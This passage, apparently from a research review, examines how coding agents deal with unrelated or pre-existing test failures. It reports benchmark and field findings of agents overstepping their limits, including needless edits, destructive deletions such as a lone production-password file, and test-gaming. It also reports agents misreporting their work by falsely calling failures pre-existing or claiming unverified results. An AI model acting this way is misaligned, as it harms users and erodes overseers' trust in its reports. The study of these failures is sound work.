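The closest substitute for an unrelated failure is probably the group of invalid tests in Guo and colleagues' first experiment, since these also keep failing after a correct fix. The agent resolved two or three fewer tasks in each group, but that could be chance. When Chen and colleagues changed GPT-5.2's prompt, 27 tasks went from unresolved to resolved and 27 went the other way, so the outcome changed on about 11% of the benchmark. If results changed that often in Guo and colleagues' 100 tasks, the total would often rise or fall by three by chance. The invalid tests were also attempts to reproduce the issue, so they may have helped the agent find roughly the right code, which an unrelated failure, such as a failing plotting test, would not do.

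TDFlow's costs suggest that bad tests waste effort even when they lower the score only slightly. The system spent an average of $1.01 per task with the developers' tests and $2.83 with its own, excluding the cost of writing the tests. Han and colleagues think the difference comes mostly from tests that did not really reproduce the issue. TDFlow can't change or drop a test once the loop has begun, and it can't stop early if a test is impossible to pass.

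If the nine old failures ended up on TDFlow's list beside the date test, all labelled as tests of the issue, nine tests would still fail after a perfect date fix. TDFlow would start nine debugging agents, send their reports to the agent that writes patches, and repeat this for up to ten rounds. If no patch passed every test, TDFlow would choose the one that passed the most tests on the list without breaking a protected one. A patch that repaired the four plotting crashes and ignored the dates would pass four tests, so TDFlow would choose it over the correct patch, which would pass only one.

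## Experiments on doing more than was asked

Agents can make unneeded changes even when no rule requires them and no test has failed. Several experiments measure this by giving an agent a task with a known limit and checking whether the agent exceeds it.

### When the right patch is empty

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built FixedBench, a benchmark made from 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They applied the reference patch to each repository before giving the agent the original bug report, so the reported bug no longer existed. The right response was to leave the program unchanged, though the agent could edit comments, documentation and tests without penalty.

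Given only the bug report, agents made needless edits to the program in 35–65% of tasks. The rate was 35.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 39.5% for GPT-5.4 mini in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.3 Codex, a larger model, had a rate of 42.4% in Sorcar, an open-source harness. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B had still higher rates.

Those conditions were favourable because the environment worked and the latest commit in the project's history was the fix. When the researchers removed the history and left the agents to set up their own environments, the rate rose to 50.0% for Sonnet and 47.5% for GPT-5.4 mini.

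Gloaguen and colleagues also used a language model to label what Sonnet did in each trajectory. Sonnet checked the project's history in 63.8% of the trajectories where it correctly left the program alone and in 31.4% of those where it made needless edits. It tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 49.2% of the first group and 30.0% of the second. In about a quarter of the trajectories with needless edits, Sonnet found that the bug was already gone but changed the program anyway.

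The model labelled 87.1% of the failed trajectories as containing an "unrelated fix", defined as a fix to a similar issue instead of the one in the report. Once the reported bug is gone, almost any real edit could fit that definition, so the figure doesn't necessarily show severe scope creep. In the date example, the agent might find that day-first dates already work and then change how the parser handles two-digit years. That edit would be unneeded, but much closer to the issue than a repair to the plotting code.

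FixedBench shows that agents tend to look for something to fix, but it does not show that failing tests prompt them to do so. Its design only requires the task's own tests to pass, so some repositories may have contained unrelated failures, and nobody recorded whether agents responded to them. A failing test could be more likely than an outdated report to prompt changes, since it shows that something is wrong, or less likely if the error message clearly identifies a missing network connection as the cause.

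Agents made fewer needless edits when the repository already contained a correct, passing test for the fixed bug. The share of tasks in which they needlessly changed the program fell from 35.0% to 27.3% for Sonnet and from 39.5% to 30.0% for GPT-5.4 mini.

### Permission to leave the code alone

The same researchers tried four instructions. The table gives the share of tasks in which each agent made needless edits.

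| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Asking the models to reproduce the bug first made no real difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Adding permission to stop produced the improvement. Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone almost as often without that permission (79.5% of runs) as with it (81.0%), so its extra edits did not come from failing to notice. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to extra high reduced needless edits by only about four percentage points, well within the margin of error.

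This result applies to pre-existing failures better than the overall failure rates do. An agent learns from a baseline run that nine tests were already failing, just as it learns that a bug is gone by trying to reproduce it, but neither check establishes that it may leave things as they are.

However, permission to stop also made the models more likely to leave real bugs unfixed. In a second experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues used 150 tasks in which a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had tried to fix the bug and failed, leaving a patch that seemed to deal with it. Given only the bug report, Sonnet wrongly left the program alone in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Permission to stop raised those figures to 81.3% and 93.6%.

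The faulty patch caused most of the drop in resolved tasks. Sonnet resolved 27.3% of these tasks without the patch, 8.7% with it, and 6.0% with both the patch and permission to stop. On ordinary tasks with an untouched bug, permission to stop did not measurably reduce the share that either model resolved.

An agent with permission to dismiss old failures could make the same mistake with the calendar export test. Requiring it to find out why the test fails before dismissing the failure may not be enough, because the agents in this experiment were told to reproduce the bug before giving up and still missed most of the faulty patches.

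### Actions the user did not authorise

An agent can also do damage while completing a task correctly. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two project files, two pieces of rubbish and an old settings file with the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five. Because it had removed the rubbish, a test of task completion would have counted the run as a success.

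Qu and colleagues' benchmark, OverEager-Bench, has 500 scenarios of this kind, covering 24 types of excess. They tested four harnesses and six models on it in about 7,500 runs. Each scenario has a set of traps, fixed rules such as "the agent deleted the password file", and a run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one. To detect this, the researchers recorded shell commands and the harness's tool log, and compared the files before and after each run.

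They also checked that each scenario could be used to distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. They scripted cautious, moderate and overeager ways of doing the task, and kept the scenario only if the overeager script set off traps that the cautious one avoided. It also had to be possible to finish the task without setting off any traps.

The researchers wrote two versions of each prompt for a separate set of 76 scenarios. The versions were identical except that one included a block headed "Scope of consent", which set out what the user allowed. All these runs used Claude Code.

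| Model | Overeager runs with the block | Overeager runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0 of 76 (0.0%) | 13 of 76 (17.1%) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 16 of 76 (21.1%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 12 of 76 (15.8%) |

Qu and colleagues see the block as a problem for benchmark designers, because an agent that can read its limits doesn't have to infer them. That is also a good reason for developers to include the block in their instructions.

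The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the effect as an upper bound. In the full set of 500, where scenarios also varied in other ways, stating the limits lowered GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That comparison is less sensitive because it used different scenarios for the prompts with and without stated limits. Results from the smaller set were also unstable. MiniMax's rate fell from 21.1% to 6.6% with a different random seed.

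Two categories in OverEager-Bench, "scope-creep" and "test-gaming", seem close to the problem of failing tests. Agents rarely set off traps in either. In a repeat of the experiment that reported results by category, three models in OpenAI's Codex CLI set off traps in seven of 75 scope-creep runs and one of 72 test-gaming runs. The other three harnesses had no such runs in either category.

These low counts are only mildly reassuring. Each category has about 25 scenarios, and each trap detects only the behavior it was written to detect. If the agent fixing the date parser also rewrote two plotting files, the run would count as overeager only if a trap covered that edit. The benchmark is better suited to detecting deleted files and exposed passwords than to detecting well-meant repairs.

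### Vague instructions and crossed boundaries

Some excess comes from instructions that don't say exactly what to change. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied this with tasks from the building, releasing and running of software, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, defines two boundaries:

- **Wrong target:** the agent acts on something other than what the user meant, such as a colleague's branch.
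- **Excess scope:** the agent does something broader or more destructive than the task needs, such as emptying a whole cache to remove one folder.

A run can cross both boundaries. Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 55.8–67.8% crossed at least one boundary, depending on the combination. Their abstract describes this as a share of all runs, but that share was 27.0–46.3%, because agents often asked a question or stopped without acting.

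The instructions were also deliberately vague. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 tasks, making the action or the object less clear and the surroundings more dangerous. Only one version in 32 was fully explicit and low-risk. The totals are therefore stress-test results, and the differences between versions are more informative.

How clearly the instruction identified the object had the largest effect. When it named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were completely safe, meaning that the agent did the right thing and nothing more. This share fell to 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. Making the intended action less clear lowered the safe share from 50.9% to 29.4%. Moving the task to a shared or live system, where a mistake would do more damage, had almost no effect on safety.

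"Keep working until the tests pass" is similarly vague because it doesn't specify which tests. An instruction that names the reported behaviour, or the test that reproduces it, would probably reduce guessing. The comparison is limited, however, because when a rounding test fails, the agent can identify the exact test but has difficulty deciding whether the failure is part of its job.

Tasks that involved a project's dependencies, such as removing a library used only for testing, may be a closer parallel. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 37.6% of these runs, the highest rate in any category that did not involve running systems. An agent with a good reason to edit the list of libraries may change more of it than it needs to. Across all categories, agents that had a fully named target and acted on it still exceeded the scope in 31.4% of runs. The models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini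 and DeepSeek-v4, so the rates may be lower for the strongest current models.

### Harnesses that stop to ask

Agents on OverEager-Bench overstepped far less in OpenHands than in the other three harnesses. OpenHands asks before it continues, while the others have more permissive defaults. The table shows the share of overeager runs for the three models that Qu and colleagues tested in all four harnesses.

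| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The rates of overstepping were 5.4–27.7% in the permissive harnesses and 0.2–4.5% in OpenHands. Sonnet was about 25 times as likely to overstep in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Agents in OpenHands completed at least as many tasks, so the lower rates there don't seem to have come from doing less work.

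Two people reviewed 50 runs, including 25 that the rules had flagged, and six of those 25 seemed to be false alarms. All six came from one category of 15 scenarios. Leaving out that category would lower any rate in the table by at most three points, and OpenHands would still have the lowest rate for every model.

It is harder to say that asking caused the difference, because only one harness in the comparison asks, and harnesses also differ in their prompts and tools. Ji and colleagues' results are another reason for some caution. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in its own Codex harness and 10.5% in the open-source OpenCode, but it crossed a boundary in about 32% of runs in both. Asking more questions doesn't help if the agent asks about the wrong things, or asks in runs where it would have done no harm.

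An agent that finds nine old failures could easily write a useful question, such as "These tests failed before I changed anything. Should I fix them?" In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer, so the OpenHands result is better evidence about agents with a person nearby than about agents that work through a list of issues overnight.

### Refactoring that an issue did not need

When a programmer mixes refactoring, which leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, with a bug fix or a new feature, researchers call it tangled refactoring. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. An issue asked for the removal of three lines of dead code, and an agent made 16,881 lines of structural changes across 89 files. In another case, the task was to fix a flaky test by raising a timeout, but the agent added so much defensive code that a developer told it to keep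 its changes to the "absolute minimum".

Such cases are not typical. Tian and colleagues examined 3,691 patches from three harnesses and 12 models for 128 Java issues that did not ask for refactoring. They used a program that identifies refactorings by comparing the code before and after a patch.

| Author | Patches with refactoring | Refactorings per patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 21.4% | 0.66 |
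| Human developers | 36.7% | 1.75 |

Agents refactored less than people did. In 10.7% of their patches, they refactored when the developers' fix did not, a rough sign of unneeded work. Refactoring appeared in 25.9% of patches from SWE-agent and 14.7% of those from OpenHands, so the set-up seemed to matter, as it also seemed to for over-editing in Xu and colleagues' comparison of a hierarchy and a single agent.

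The researchers asked two language models whether each of the agents' refactorings was necessary for the issue and whether it was safe. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 46% of the refactorings as unnecessary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 58% that way. The paper reports that 50–71% of the patches containing refactoring had at least one unnecessary or unsafe refactoring, which works out to about 11–15% of all the agents' patches.

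Humans did not check these judgements on a large scale. The models did not assess the developers' refactorings, so the study cannot show whether agents do more needless refactoring than people.

Patches with refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as patch size and task difficulty. Refactoring had no clear link to whether a patch resolved its issue. An agent that is handling a task poorly might both refactor code and break it, so the refactoring may not be what stopped these patches from compiling.

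Tian and colleagues then tried to repair the patches with a tool called RefUntangle. It works after the agent has finished:

1. List the refactorings in the patch.
2. Ask a language model whether each one is necessary and safe.
3. Keep those that are both, mark necessary but unsafe ones for repair, and mark unnecessary ones for removal.
4. Have the model rewrite the patch accordingly.

They applied it to patches that had been marked for changes and had not resolved their issues.

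| Model | Patches | Compiled before | Compiled after | Newly resolved issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 476 | 94 (19.8%) | 141 (29.6%) | 6 (1.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 | 70 (18.9%) | 174 (47.0%) | 16 (4.3%) |

Many more patches compiled, but few resolved their issue. In one that did, an agent had correctly changed how a Java library handled missing values but also pasted an unrelated test class over the top of a source file. RefUntangle removed the pasted code, and the patch then passed every test.

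That example also shows why the cause of the improvement is unclear. The detection program classed the pasted code as a refactoring, although it looks more like an editing accident. RefUntangle repaired code as well as removing it, and Tian and colleagues did not compare it with asking the same model to fix the patch. A second attempt by a capable model might have helped even without focusing on refactoring. Tian and colleagues also left out patches that already worked, so the experiment does not show how often the tool would break a working fix.

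The study doesn't record whether failing tests prompted any of the refactoring. Its refactoring detector would also miss many repairs to old failures. Correcting the rounding bug, for example, would change the code's behaviour, so it would not be a refactoring. Still, RefUntangle's question of whether each change is necessary could apply to any unrelated repair in a patch.

### Defects that nobody mentioned

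An agent that does only what an issue says may leave problems for other people to find. For example, a contributor changed *pytest*, a Python testing tool, to recognise virtual environments (isolated sets of installed packages) by looking for a standard marker file. Conda, a popular tool for making such environments, did not create that file, and users were reporting failures within 23 days. The original request would not have mentioned conda, but a careful programmer might have thought of it.

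Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, built a benchmark called Foresight-SWE from 212 cases like this. Each case has a pull request that introduced a defect and a second one that fixed it, typically about three months later. The agent gets the code from before the first pull request and a description of that pull request's task. The researchers then run the tests from both pull requests. To pass fully, the agent must complete the task and avoid the defect, which it hasn't been told about.

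On average, 11 models completed the original task in 60.7% of cases but passed fully in only 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest full-pass rate, 24.5%. In one case, changing the order of two steps made the program read a list twice when it could be read only once. All 11 models missed this defect, which a one-line change would have prevented.

Five of the models resolved 91.2% of cases on average when given a description of the defect, compared with a full score of 19.9% when they had to anticipate it. Patel and colleagues chose only cases in which the original developers had missed the defect, so the low scores do not show that agents have less foresight than people.

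These defects differ from the nine failures in the date example. The agent's fix for day-first dates might, for instance, make the parser read 2021-03-04 as 3 April, when it used to read it correctly as 4 March. Preventing this is part of the job because the agent's own change would cause it, whereas the rounding bug would be there even if the agent had done nothing.

A baseline run exposes the rounding bug but not the problem with 2021-03-04, because that problem does not exist yet. If the project has no test for that format, later runs won't expose it either. To find it, the agent has to think about who else uses the parser and write a test, and time spent on the plotting library would not help with that.

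Patel and colleagues also tried to encourage foresight. In one instruction, they asked the agent to consider edge cases and details missing from the description. In another, they asked it to review its patch after finishing. In the table, the first figure is the share of cases in which the agent completed the original task, and the second is the share in which it also avoided the later defect.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
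|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 84.4% / 18.4% | 77.8% / 24.5% | 59.9% / 17.0% |
| Consider edge cases | 82.5% / 31.6% | 75.5% / 32.5% | 44.8% / 13.7% |
| Review the patch | 69.8% / 24.1% | 68.4% / 35.8% | 57.1% / 18.4% |
| Both | 70.3% / 32.5% | 64.6% / 35.8% | 42.5% / 14.2% |

Asking about edge cases helped the first two models considerably and did little harm to their original tasks, but it made Sonnet 5 worse in both respects. Review raised every model's full score but caused some original tasks to fail. In a case from *aiohttp*, a Python networking library, the instruction to consider edge cases led Opus 5 to anticipate the later defect, but also to make extra clean-up changes that broke the tests for the original task.

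The benchmark does not penalise needless defensive code, so an agent could raise its score by adding checks everywhere. FixedBench has the opposite bias, since its main test counts every edit to the program as a mistake. Neither measures whether an agent can distinguish a risk in its own change from a fault that was already there.

Foresight-SWE therefore gives good reason to avoid overly narrow instructions, but little reason to have agents repair old failures. An agent told to "leave unrelated failures alone" can still protect the 2021-03-04 format, while one told to "make the smallest possible change" might not check it. Nobody has tested either instruction on these tasks.

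## Records of coding agents in everyday use

Researchers who design a task can decide in advance what counts as doing too much. In ordinary work nobody writes that limit down, so studies of real use rely mainly on developers' complaints and rejected pull requests to tell when an agent went wrong.

### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. A session is one logged conversation between a developer and an agent, in a code editor or on the command line. Most of the sessions (14,789) came from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations as files, which some developers publish along with their code. The rest came from SWE-chat, a collection of command-line sessions that developers had agreed to share.

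The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find and label the complaints in three passes:

1. The model read each session and wrote a record, with quotations, of every breakdown that the developer had objected to or corrected.
2. It checked whether the quotations supported each record, and kept 16,118 of 29,896.
3. It labelled the remaining episodes by what went wrong, why, what it cost and whether anyone put it right.

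Two people reviewed 200 of the kept records and judged 93% of them genuine. For another 100, two researchers agreed on labels for what went wrong, and the model's labels matched theirs 84% of the time.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
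| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |

An episode can have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The percentages are shares of the 16,118 episodes, not of sessions. The 10.20% for overreach is about 1,640 episodes, and even if each came from a different session, only 8% of sessions would contain one.

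Agents usually overreached by treating a question as permission to change something, or a narrow task as permission to add much more. In one session, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent changed the slide's shape, but the developer had wanted landscape. The labels don't record whether a failing test prompted the extra work.

Tang and colleagues' study probably undercounts scope creep, because it counts an episode only if the developer objected. It would miss an agent that repaired the rounding bug while fixing dates if the developer merged the result without complaint. The second pass discarded about 2,060 records of unrequested work that the developer had not complained about, more than the number of overreach episodes it kept. Some of those developers may have been glad of the extra work, and others may have deleted it without comment. The first-pass prompt also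 instructed the model not to record self-initiated refactoring or other work that nobody had asked for, which may have removed some genuine complaints. OverEager-Bench, by contrast, counts an excess whether or not the user notices it.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Overreach also fell as a share of episodes, so complaints about it became rarer relative to use. Violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share. The increase in inaccurate self-reports is less certain, because it was not statistically significant when the researchers looked at editor and command-line sessions separately.

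Any such rate depends heavily on what counts as a complaint. *SWE-chat*, the paper on the second collection, reports that users push back in 44% of turns, if corrections, failure reports and interruptions all count as pushback. Tang and colleagues found only about one episode per 20 developer messages in command-line sessions.

### Why agents' pull requests go unmerged

Alonso and colleagues cite a study of about 33,000 pull requests as evidence that CI failures and regressions are among the most common reasons for rejecting agents' work. The study supports the claim about CI failures better than the claim about regressions.

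In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Maintainers merged 71.5% of them, but only 64% of the bug fixes. The researchers sampled 600 rejected pull requests to read by hand, but 38 were no longer available, which left 562.

| Main reason for rejection | Pull requests | Share of 562 |
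|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 | 40.6% |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | 25.3% |
| CI or test failure | 99 | 17.6% |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | 6.0% |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | 4.3% |
| Other | 35 | 6.2% |

The paper's percentages are slightly lower because they use 600 as the denominator. It has no category for regressions or excessive size, though some of the 99 CI failures may well be regressions. Complaints about size appear among the unwanted features, where one maintainer wrote "This is a LOT to review" and asked for smaller pull requests. Ehsani and colleagues report that maintainers often want focused changes and discourage mixing real work with unrelated edits, but don't count how often such mixing led to a rejection.

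Across the full set, unmerged pull requests tended to be larger than merged ones and to fail more CI checks. In a random pair of one unmerged and one merged pull request, the unmerged one was 17 percentage points more likely to have changed more lines than the other than to have changed fewer. The difference was 10 points for the number of files changed and 24 points for failed CI checks. Each additional failed check was associated with 15% lower odds of merging. These differences are fairly small, and they don't show that size caused the rejections, since larger pull requests may also involve harder tasks.

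Two other studies differ on how often test failures keep agents' bug fixes from being merged. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked at 8,106 bug-fix pull requests and found that the two most common causes of non-merging were failing tests and someone else having already fixed the issue. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes only 21 rejections to CI failures and one to a breaking change. All three studies use the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, so agreement between them would not be independent confirmation.

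### Failures that agents caused or inherited

Ehsani and colleagues define a CI failure as one that the pull request's "own changes" caused, but they don't describe running the same checks on the code without those changes. For the full set of pull requests, they used the status of each one's last commit, which shows whether the checks failed but not whether they were already failing before the changes. One comment they quote as an example of a CI failure asks the agent to resolve merge conflicts, which arise when other people's edits overlap with the agent's and can occur without a failing test.

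*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* uses a category that explicitly covers both failing tests and infrastructure problems. We therefore can't tell from either study how many agent pull requests went unmerged because of a failure that existed before the agent's changes.

In the project that Meiklejohn describes, a pull request could fail its checks because of problems in a completely different part of the application. One script for updating the database required a user called queenofthemean, and it failed because a fresh CI database had no such user. Other scripts failed because old records lacked a field that the database now required.

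Someone could sort the 99 CI failures by looking up the checks on the commit each pull request started from. If the same check had failed there with the same error, the agent probably inherited the failure. The sample would still leave out any pull requests that maintainers merged after recognising and ignoring an inherited failure.

Comparing test results with and without a change can still attribute a failure to the wrong change. WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, has a CI system that makes this comparison for proposed changes. In September, Roy (2026) reported in *JSC EWS blames the pull request author for pre-existing flaky test failures* that if a flaky test failed with the change and passed without it, the system labeled it a new failure. The system had a database of past results that could have identified flaky tests, but the comparison used the unfiltered list of failures.

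Repeating the baseline run is a slow way to catch intermittent failures. An agent would need 45 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure from a test that fails in 5% of runs. Re-running the apparent new failure takes much less work.

### Calling a failure old without checking

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a failure it caused as one that already existed. Suppose its fix for a date bug breaks the calendar export. It sees the export test fail, reports "one pre-existing failure, unrelated to this change", and submits the patch. That report gives the developer a reason to ignore the test that would have revealed the regression.

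A baseline run can support an agent's claim that a test failure is "pre-existing", but not that it is "unrelated". An agent that makes either claim without checking is guessing, even if it turns out to be right.

Tang and colleagues describe an agent that wrongly dismissed a build failure. A developer showed the agent a failed build on Netlify, a service for hosting websites, with errors in several named source files. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the current project and blamed outdated Netlify settings. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors from the same files. The log doesn't show whether the agent had written the faulty code, so the failure was not necessarily a regression the agent had caused.

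Developers of coding agents have also reported that the agents made unsupported claims during internal use. Anthropic (2026) published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to a commentary on the card, *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the company reviewed 886 internal sessions with a near-final version of Mythos 5. It found 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it claimed to have finished or verified work when it had not. Claude did the initial screening, and staff then grouped the results.

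In one of those sessions, the model blamed a software release for an alert that had gone off three and a half minutes before the release. It had repeated a sub-agent's claim without comparing the times. An agent that dismisses a new failure as old makes the opposite mistake by skipping the same check. In another session, the model described a pull request as "verified by tonight's run", although the code had changed since that run.

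More than one model has this problem. Anthropic reports a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, though the finding is about answers in general rather than tests. In *Claude Code* (2025), one developer complains that a September 2025 version of the tool often forgot to run all the tests, or ignored failures and tried to commit broken code. Some users now forbid agents to call a problem "pre-existing" without filing a ticket for it, as Knowledge Space's *agent scope evasion* recommends, which suggests that they have seen agents use this excuse before.

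*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives the closest available rate. It looked for "overselling" in 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from its researchers' own work. An agent oversells if a reasonable user would think the work more complete or better tested than the log supports. Claude Opus 5 judged each session, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every finding Opus marked as severe. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

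A false claim that a failure is pre-existing could count as overselling, since the definition includes expressing certainty about something the agent never checked. But severe cases had to be blatant or have serious consequences, and the judge's instructions excluded honest mistakes. An agent that sincerely but wrongly blames the calendar export failure on the old code would probably not be among the 1.8%. Tang and colleagues' figures for misdiagnosis and misreporting don't show how often agents make such false claims either, because both categories cover much more than failing tests.

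### What a useful log would record

These records come from people who chose to share them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample favours early adopters and underrepresents private projects. Developers also complain only about problems they notice, and they are less likely to notice one when the agent confidently calls a test failure "pre-existing".

The logs are incomplete. In over a third of the records that the second pass discarded, the model had assumed that an agent failed to do something when the log might not have shown the action. The absence of a baseline run from a log is therefore weak evidence that the agent never made one. Tang and colleagues also shortened long agent messages by cutting out the middle, which might have contained the name of a failing test.

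A log designed to study both errors would need more than the conversation.

| What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The exact instructions, including when to stop | Whether the agent had to clear every failure |
| The starting commit, library versions and network access | Whether someone else can reproduce the failures |
| Baseline results with full error messages | Which failures the agent inherited |
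| The version of the code used in every later test run | Whether a passing result applies to the final patch |
| Repeat runs of tests whose results changed | Which of the changes were flaky |
| Each claim that a failure is old or unrelated, with its evidence | Whether the agent checked or guessed |
| Steps and edits spent on each failure, including edits it undid | Detours that the patch does not reveal |

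With such logs, researchers could calculate how often agents tried to repair unrelated failures in sessions that had them. To measure wrongly dismissed failures, researchers would need both the share of "pre-existing" claims that are false and the share of agent-caused regressions that agents dismissed as pre-existing. Suppose agents call 200 failures pre-existing, and re-running those tests on the original code shows that they were right about 190. Then 5% of the claims are false. But if the agents caused 20 regressions in those sessions, the 10 they dismissed are half of the total.

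## Ways to keep an agent on its issue

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions. In April 2025, OpenAI added a new version of Codex CLI to its public repository with this line in the built-in prompt: "Ignore unrelated bugs or broken tests; it is not your responsibility to fix them." The prompt also included instructions to keep changes minimal and focused on the task, and not to fix old errors that the project's automatic checks found on lines the agent hadn't touched.

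That sentence lets the agent stop while the rounding tests still fail. Gloaguen and colleagues found that permission to stop did more to prevent needless edits than an instruction to reproduce the bug first. But the prompt doesn't explain how to recognise an unrelated failure, so an agent could dismiss the calendar export test too. The word "ignore" also gives the agent no reason to mention the rounding bug, which the user would probably want to know about. No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of this wording.

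The sentence does not appear in the starter prompt that OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends for a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex. That prompt is for developers who build their own harnesses, so Codex itself may use different wording. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* says the company tuned the prompt for qualities including correctness, completeness and a "bias for action". The prompt tells the agent to persist until the task is "fully handled end-to-end". A GPT-5.1 prompt reproduced in Tech Dev Notes' *gpt 5 1 prompt* also tells the agent to try to resolve any blockers itself.

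An agent could mistake a crashing plotting test for a blocker and start repairing it. Neither of the later prompts includes an instruction to do this, and a capable model may leave the test alone anyway, but developers who use the starter prompt would be wise to add a limit on unrelated repairs.

Developers can tell an agent to stay on its issue in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for agents in a project's repository. Vaughan (2026), in *Why 'Always Run Tests' in AGENTS.md Makes Things Worse*, warns that agents may not see the end of a file longer than 150 lines. He also objects to the common instruction to "run tests", because it gives the agent a goal without forbidding the easiest way to reach it, weakening a failing test.

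### The rule that every failure must be fixed

Some teams instead tell their agents to fix every failing test, even those that seem unrelated to the issue. The strictest version is SkillsMP's *no-pre-existing-failures* instruction file, which reads, "If a test fails, you broke it. Fix it before proceeding." It also bars the agent from calling any failure old, flaky or unrelated.

Knowledge Space recommends a milder rule. The agent must fix every bug it encounters unless one of five exceptions applies:

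- it lacks the necessary data or credentials;
- it lacks a library or tool, and installing it needs a decision from someone else;
- people have to choose between several valid designs;
- the repair would touch more than ten files or two systems;
- the code is in a repository it can't reach.

It must record anything it postpones in a file of open problems.

The best argument for such rules is that tolerated failures hide new ones. If a project's CI is always red, a developer can't tell from the red mark that the calendar export broke this morning. After a few weeks of this, people may stop looking. Old failures also add time and expense to every later task. Meiklejohn puts the direct CI waste from his badly designed test suite at about $60. He estimates that agents debugging symptoms of the same underlying problem accounted for most of a $180 bill, an evening's work and about two million tokens.

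The rules also take away an excuse for avoiding work. Knowledge Space cites a log in which an agent avoided work 173 times in 17 days, for example by calling a bug an existing issue. The count is second-hand, and the page's breakdown adds up to only 149. Forty of those were requests for permission, such as asking whether to continue, which may have been reasonable. The page also claims that banning the word "pre-existing" led the agent to make the same excuse in other words.

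These are good reasons for someone to fix the old failures, but they don't require the agent working on dates to do it in the same pull request. The strict rule also makes the agent wrongly assume that its date edit caused the two download failures. If it believes this, it will look for the cause in the parser and may undo a correct fix. Under Knowledge Space's exceptions, it could probably postpone the download tests, but it would still have to repair the rounding bug, and also the plotting crashes unless they involved more than ten files.

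Knowledge Space enforces its rule with a script that runs the tests whenever the agent tries to finish and sends the agent back to work if any fail. To avoid an endless loop, the script lets the agent stop on its next attempt, even if tests still fail. A test that fails because there is no network connection would therefore cause only one extra round of work.

A team could get most of the benefit of a fix-everything rule by giving each old failure its own issue and clearing those issues before agents start on anything else. Until then, a maintainer can mark the tests as expected to fail. In pytest, the suite can then pass, and pytest still reports any marked test that unexpectedly succeeds. If the mark specifies an error type, pytest treats any other type as an ordinary failure. Agents shouldn't be allowed to add these marks, because they could use them to get past any test. Nobody seems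 to have compared a fix-everything rule with separate repairs, so the case for either rests on reasoning and anecdotes.

### Comparing tests before and after

A full baseline comparison takes six steps:

1. Copy the starting version of the project into a separate folder, and don't edit that copy.
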